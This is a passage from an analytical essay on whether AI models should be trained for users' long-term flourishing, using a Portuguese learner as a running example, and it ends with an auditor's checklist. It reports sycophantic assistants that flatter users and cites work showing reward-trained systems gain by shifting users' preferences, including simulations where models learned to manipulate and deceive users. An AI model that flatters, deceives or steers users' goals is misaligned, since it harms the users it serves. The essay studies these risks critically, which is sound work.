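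According to The Decoder, OpenAI judges ChatGPT's success partly by whether people feel they are making progress, not only by whether they return. That feeling is closer to a long-term good than a return visit is, but a flattering tutor could produce it in a student who is making none.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to its constitution and promises to report departures, for instance in the system cards it publishes about its models. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and has published test scenarios that measure how closely they do. These reports and tests cover what models write, and neither the constitution nor the Model Spec commits its company to publishing regular figures on whether users gained skills, finished projects or kept their friends.

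The companies have released some research on users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to the company's study of emotional use of ChatGPT and to a randomized trial with MIT Media Lab on chatbots' psychological and social effects. Anthropic's researchers contributed to the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Such studies are useful, but they appear only when a company chooses to do them, so readers cannot use them to check whether this year's model serves people better than last year's did.

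### Whether ordinary preference training is good enough

Many developers would defend ordinary preference training as the better default because it produces assistants that are pleasant, widely useful and good at most of what people ask for. An assistant that optimizes for someone's long-term well-being might be preachy or intrusive, and people might abandon it for one that simply does what they ask. Anderson and colleagues largely accept this for tasks such as summarizing and coding, where users can judge the result immediately. They ask only that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that optimizes for long-term well-being.

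Such training may make assistants less popular, but the evidence is mixed. Simulated shoppers were much less satisfied with the assistants trained with hindsight, but real shoppers rated the two versions almost equally, even before they learned the outcome. People discussing policy questions, however, gave clearly lower ratings to the more accurate version of an assistant. Users may mind honesty less when it is about a television than when it is about their own opinions.

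The exemption for coding is also too broad. A programmer who wants working software can judge the result immediately, but the programmers who learned a new library with an assistant finished their tasks and then did worse on the quiz. Whether a quick preference is a good enough guide depends on the person's goal, and people can make the same request whether they want finished code or want to learn how to write it.

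Another objection is that companies can leave training unchanged and adjust the product around the model through its instructions, reminders or interface. These changes are faster to make, and a company can reverse them in an afternoon. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for short-term approval will keep counteracting them, and that later optimization of the product may gradually undo them.

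The evidence supports the objection more than that reply suggests. In the trial that gave high school students a protective version of GPT-4, instructions alone largely prevented the harm. Instructions also made GPT-5.4-mini much more likely to end with the right answer when a user pressed for a wrong one. OpenAI first responded to the harm from its April update by changing the model's instructions, which it says mitigated much of that harm.

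It withdrew the model the next day anyway. Instructions may also be least dependable in long conversations, where a user can keep pressing a tutor that started by asking questions until it gives the answers. No published trial has compared an assistant retrained on delayed outcomes with the same assistant given good instructions, and then measured what users could do months later. Until then, a developer has good reason to start with instructions, which cost little, and to retrain if follow-up tests show that users are still worse off.

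## Letting users set the goal and limiting new harms

Retraining an assistant, rewriting its instructions and changing a ranking all require someone to decide what the system should aim for. This has been easy so far because the learner's goal hasn't changed. Suppose instead that after a year she gives up Portuguese because her father is ill and she would rather spend her evenings with him. A system built to make her fluent could resist her decision, obey it or ask her about it. The right response depends on who has the authority to say what is good for her.

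### Four sources of authority

If the developer decides, the feed keeps showing her lessons. That may even be right for the average learner, since some people who quit in the second year would later be glad of a push. But the developer knows nothing about her father. Sharma and colleagues argue that each person has to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. Developers still have to set the defaults and protect third parties. For example, a man may sincerely want help winning every quarrel with his wife, and Anderson and colleagues would limit the harm an assistant can do to third parties such as the wife.

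A user's stated goals are a better guide, but they change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she asks for now or defeat the purpose of her earlier request.

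The learner's case is easier, because her earlier self would probably accept her reason for stopping. The system should follow her latest request, but it can be hard to tell whether she has decided to stop or is just having a bad evening. When she sets the goal, she could leave instructions such as "If I say I want to stop, ask me why, and check again in a week." A company should also ask users about their goals periodically. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's higher-level goals can shift over months, while existing evaluations and training methods assume fixed preferences.

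At the end of the third year, she will know more than she does now, and she might say that stopping was right. That answer would come too late to guide the assistant in the second year, so a developer would have to predict it from the answers of earlier users, whose fathers were not ill. The assistant may also have influenced her answer.

Groups have already helped write rules for assistants. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which a demographically representative group of about a thousand people worked with Anthropic to draft principles for a model. The model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. A group of language learners could sensibly agree that an assistant should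 ask one question before dropping a goal, but they could not decide whether this learner should look after her father, and a majority's rule might suit her badly. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want such assemblies to map disagreements and leave groups free to adopt their own version.

The system should therefore aim at what the learner, on reflection, wants now. Groups are better suited to setting default rules, and developers are better suited to setting limits that protect other people. The learner's later judgment is most useful as a check on the company.

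### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If someone learning Portuguese asked for help with an email in the language, the concierge would write it, the collaborator would draft it with her, and the coach would point to the verb she got wrong and have her try again. The company would describe in plain language what changes with each role, including when the assistant will object.

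An assistant that objects has to explain why briefly and without moralizing, citing the user's own goals or evidence. For example, it could say, "You said in March that you wanted to write these yourself." The user can then override the objection, change the goal or switch roles. When the learner says she is giving up Portuguese, a coach may ask whether something has gone wrong, but it has to accept her answer.

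Anderson and colleagues also want a coach to respond to patterns that develop over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The coach could first name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role, and save stronger suggestions for when more is at stake.

Calling an assistant a "coach" does not guarantee that it will challenge users. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit with replies from three leading models. A model acting as judge classed 46.2% of the human replies as constructive comfort, compared with between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies. The study then examined a small open model more closely. Where the human reply had challenged the writer, the model produced a constructive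 challenge in only 7.9% of cases, even with six attempts at each. When the model was told what kind of reply the situation called for, the figure rose to about 22% in a smaller set of cases.

Training that model to imitate human advice made it more willing to challenge people, but much of the challenge was merely harsh. A better method used the human replies to choose the approach, let the model write the words, and then rewarded quality. In a blind comparison, 159 people experienced in giving advice expected this version to help more in the long run than the original, and liked it about as much. They also thought it more likely to do harm. These were onlookers' predictions, and nobody tracked what happened to the people who had asked for advice. Still, a company that offers a "coach" should test how it behaves, and whether it hurts people, before relying on that label.

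Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in does not end paternalism, because defaults, labels and how an interface presents the options can still steer people. They want someone to audit those design choices too. The default probably matters most because few people ever use a recommender's controls. A company that makes "concierge" the default effectively chooses it for most users, including some who would have picked "coach" if asked. Making "coach" the default would impose it on people who object to being influenced at all. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Asking every user to choose once, with the options in random order, would reduce the problem.

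Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition by what the user has authorized. In consented guidance, people give a system permission to help them act on their own deeper goals from day to day. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals. A nightly lesson is guidance while the learner wants to be reminded of her plan. It is an imposition if it continues after she has withdrawn the plan, or if her only authorization was a box the company had ticked for her.

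### Whether anyone can optimize another person's flourishing

Some critics think that optimizing for a user's flourishing rests on a mistaken idea of flourishing, even when the user has authorized it. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes its title from John Stuart Mill, who compared human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces, not a machine built after a model. The essay combines this with Aristotle's view that people become good by practising good action. If flourishing is the activity of directing one's own life, a system that makes all the right choices for a person takes away the flourishing it was meant to provide and makes the person "the patient of optimization rather than its architect".

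Better data would not solve this problem, according to the essay. Past behaviour doesn't show who someone is trying to become, and earlier recommendations may have shaped it. Even following users' stated wishes may achieve little. Someone who asks for more arthouse films will get them, but the films may have no bearing on the life that person wants.

The objection is strongest for projects and major decisions. A man who lets an assistant choose the subject, structure and argument of his town history has given away much of what made it his. The objection has less force against help with the conditions for a good life. A feed that puts Portuguese lessons first because the user asked still leaves the studying to her. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction about lost skills. In their view, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss unless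 they needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. The objection also depends on a theory of well-being that a hedonist would reject.

A feed also cannot avoid influencing the learner by ignoring her goals, since it has to put something at the top of the screen. The essay allows for this influence, accepting tools that extend a person's deliberation, as a map does, and objecting to those that replace it. An assistant could show people the options it did not recommend, point out conflicts between their commitments, and ask them to approve any change that affects their deeper goals. People should also be able to leave and take their data with them. For the learner, this might mean a monthly page that shows how she split her evenings between comedy and lessons and lets her choose what she wants next month, with no option already selected.

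### The data that long-term measurement needs

To find out whether an assistant helped someone keep their friends, a company has to learn who those friends are and ask about them again a year later. These follow-ups can produce a file on a person's loneliness, regrets and failures that is far more intimate than a record of clicks. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that follow-ups should be voluntary, collect as little as possible and protect privacy by design, and that the alternative is to keep using engagement targets that nobody audits.

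That reply justifies some measurement, but not a file on every user, because evaluation needs only a sample. By the earlier calculation, a three-year trial of two rankings needs about 980 learners in each group, so the company could pay about 2,000 volunteers and leave everyone else alone. An outside research group could hold the volunteers' answers and give the company only averages. But volunteers may differ from people who refuse to take part, perhaps because those who refuse have more to hide or trust the company less.

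Privacy protection can also limit what researchers learn. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow a user from one month to the next. A survey that asks a volunteer to name five friends collects data about people who never agreed to it. Researchers could let her use initials, and contact the friends only through her.

An assistant that adapts to each user's long-term goals needs lasting information about each user. This is more dangerous than a survey, because the same information makes manipulation easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that a model that understands someone's values, biases and vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them. Over time, it could shift their preferences to suit the company. The learner's assistant needs to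 store her goal of speaking Portuguese, but a company could forbid it to store that she gives in most easily when she is lonely, which it does not need to know.

### Rewarding a system for changing what people want

A system trained to win a user's approval can improve its score by serving the user better or by changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second route with the example of Bob, who would hate to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, judged by his original wishes, and +100 at each later step, judged by his new ones. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. An objective that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step therefore favours converting him when the sum covers three or more steps.

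They prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person has one of two sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If the system can earn more reward per step in the long run after changing the person's preferences than it ever could without changing them, then every optimal strategy changes them when the horizon is long enough.

Optimizing over a longer horizon is the usual remedy for neglected long-term goods. It discourages influence that lowers later reward, as when people who have seen too much clickbait stop trusting a feed. But it also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence and makes more of them worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence users.

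Suppose an assistant's reward is a language learner's final verdict. The assistant can teach her, or it can spend a year telling her that few adults become fluent and that she is fine as she is. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 10 according to two sets of wishes she might have.

| What the assistant does | If she wants to be fluent | If she is content without Portuguese | Her wishes at the end | Final verdict |
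|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches her | 8 | 3 | To be fluent | 8 |
| Talks her out of it | 1 | 9 | Content without it | 9 |
| No assistant | 4 | 5 | To be fluent | 4 |

Training an assistant on the user's final rating rewards it for talking her out of her original goal. Her rating of 9 would be sincere, so asking more carefully would not help. The simulated outcomes that stopped the shopping chatbots from lying would not necessarily help either, because those shoppers' requirements stayed the same throughout.

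Scoring the assistant by her initial wishes favours teaching. But an assistant trained that way would keep pushing lessons on her after her father fell ill. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in, and they adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that it can also make people miserable. In the example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant trained on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

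The paper compares eight objectives and finds faults in all of them. One of the eight is a cautious test, which a system passes if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as having no system. Teaching fails this test because a contented learner would rate teaching 3 and having no assistant 5. Only the last row of the table passes. If she would enjoy the lessons anyway and rate them 6, teaching would pass too.

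Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a test would probably recommend doing nothing in many real cases. They think influence is unavoidable and often good, as it is when a teacher gives someone a love of Brazilian novels. Their proposal combines several limits. The person should endorse the result afterwards, and the system should not move their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with a human tutor:

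Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the distance between what the person wants at time t with the system and what they would have wanted under the baseline. δ is the maximum distance allowed at any one time, and B limits the total.

A company could approximate this with a holdout, keeping some learners on the old assistant and asking both groups every few months how much they want to speak Portuguese, from 0 to 10. Suppose the averages are 8, 7, 7 and 6 on the old assistant and 8, 6, 5 and 3 on the new one. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. The new assistant fails if δ is 2, because the last gap is larger, or if B is 5, because the total is larger. It fails even if the learners who gave up say they are happy about it.

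The gap doesn't show whether the change was bad, because the new assistant may have told people honestly how long fluency takes. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits is that a system should not increase factual errors that affect what people want. To test this, researchers could ask learners in both groups how many hours of practice a conversation in Portuguese requires. If the new assistant's users give less accurate answers, they have probably given up for a bad reason. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance open, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone with an addiction.

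Chatbots can influence what people value, at least for a while. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions made people's moral judgments harsher or more lenient for at least two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, found that people temporarily shifted towards personal concerns after talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, compared with reading a fixed AI reply.

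Consent may not prevent this. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, even if they had not chosen it at first. None of these systems was improving a score by changing its users' goals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports something closer to that. In its simulations, models trained on user feedback learned to steer simulated users away from actions that would lead to bad ratings. It is unknown whether models trained on verdicts given months later would steer real people in the same way.

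Until this is known, a company can reduce the risk by using people's later verdicts to evaluate a system but not to train it. It can train the system on results that persuasion alone cannot improve, such as a conversation test taken without the system's help. This works for skills, but the person's own account is often the main evidence about friendships and major decisions, so the company also has to watch for changes in what people want.

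### A checklist for an outside reviewer

An auditor, journalist or regulator who wants to check a company's claim to serve long-term goods can ask for six things.

| Item | What to ask for | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | What each mode is optimized for, and who chose it | "User well-being", with no definition |
| Horizon | How long after use the training objective and the evaluation count consequences | "Long-term satisfaction", with no period given |
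| Measure | An outcome, named before the trial, that flattery and extra use cannot raise by themselves | Return visits, or a benchmark that grades only the model's text |
| Holdout result | The difference between groups, including people who left, with response rates and the share in each group who gave up their goal | Rising scores among current users |
| User's controls | What users can set, override and delete, what the default is, and how many people change it | A settings page that hardly anyone opens |
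| Evidence that a bad result changed the product | A launch blocked, a feature withdrawn or a weight changed, with the date and the figure that prompted it | A promise to do better |

The reviewer can test some of the answers directly by opening two new accounts, stating a goal in only one, and checking whether the feed or assistant treats them differently. A month later, the reviewer could withdraw the goal and count how many days the reminders continue. A holdout result from two models ago is weak evidence about the current product. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to repeat their evaluations after every major update and to publish summaries that show whether a new model agrees with users more or less than the last one.

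The last item is the hardest to satisfy with good intentions alone. OpenAI only partly met it in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, because it was responding to complaints rather than to its own tests. Better evidence would be a company stopping a launch because a follow-up found that users had lost a skill or regretted a decision, even though ratings and return visits were still rising.
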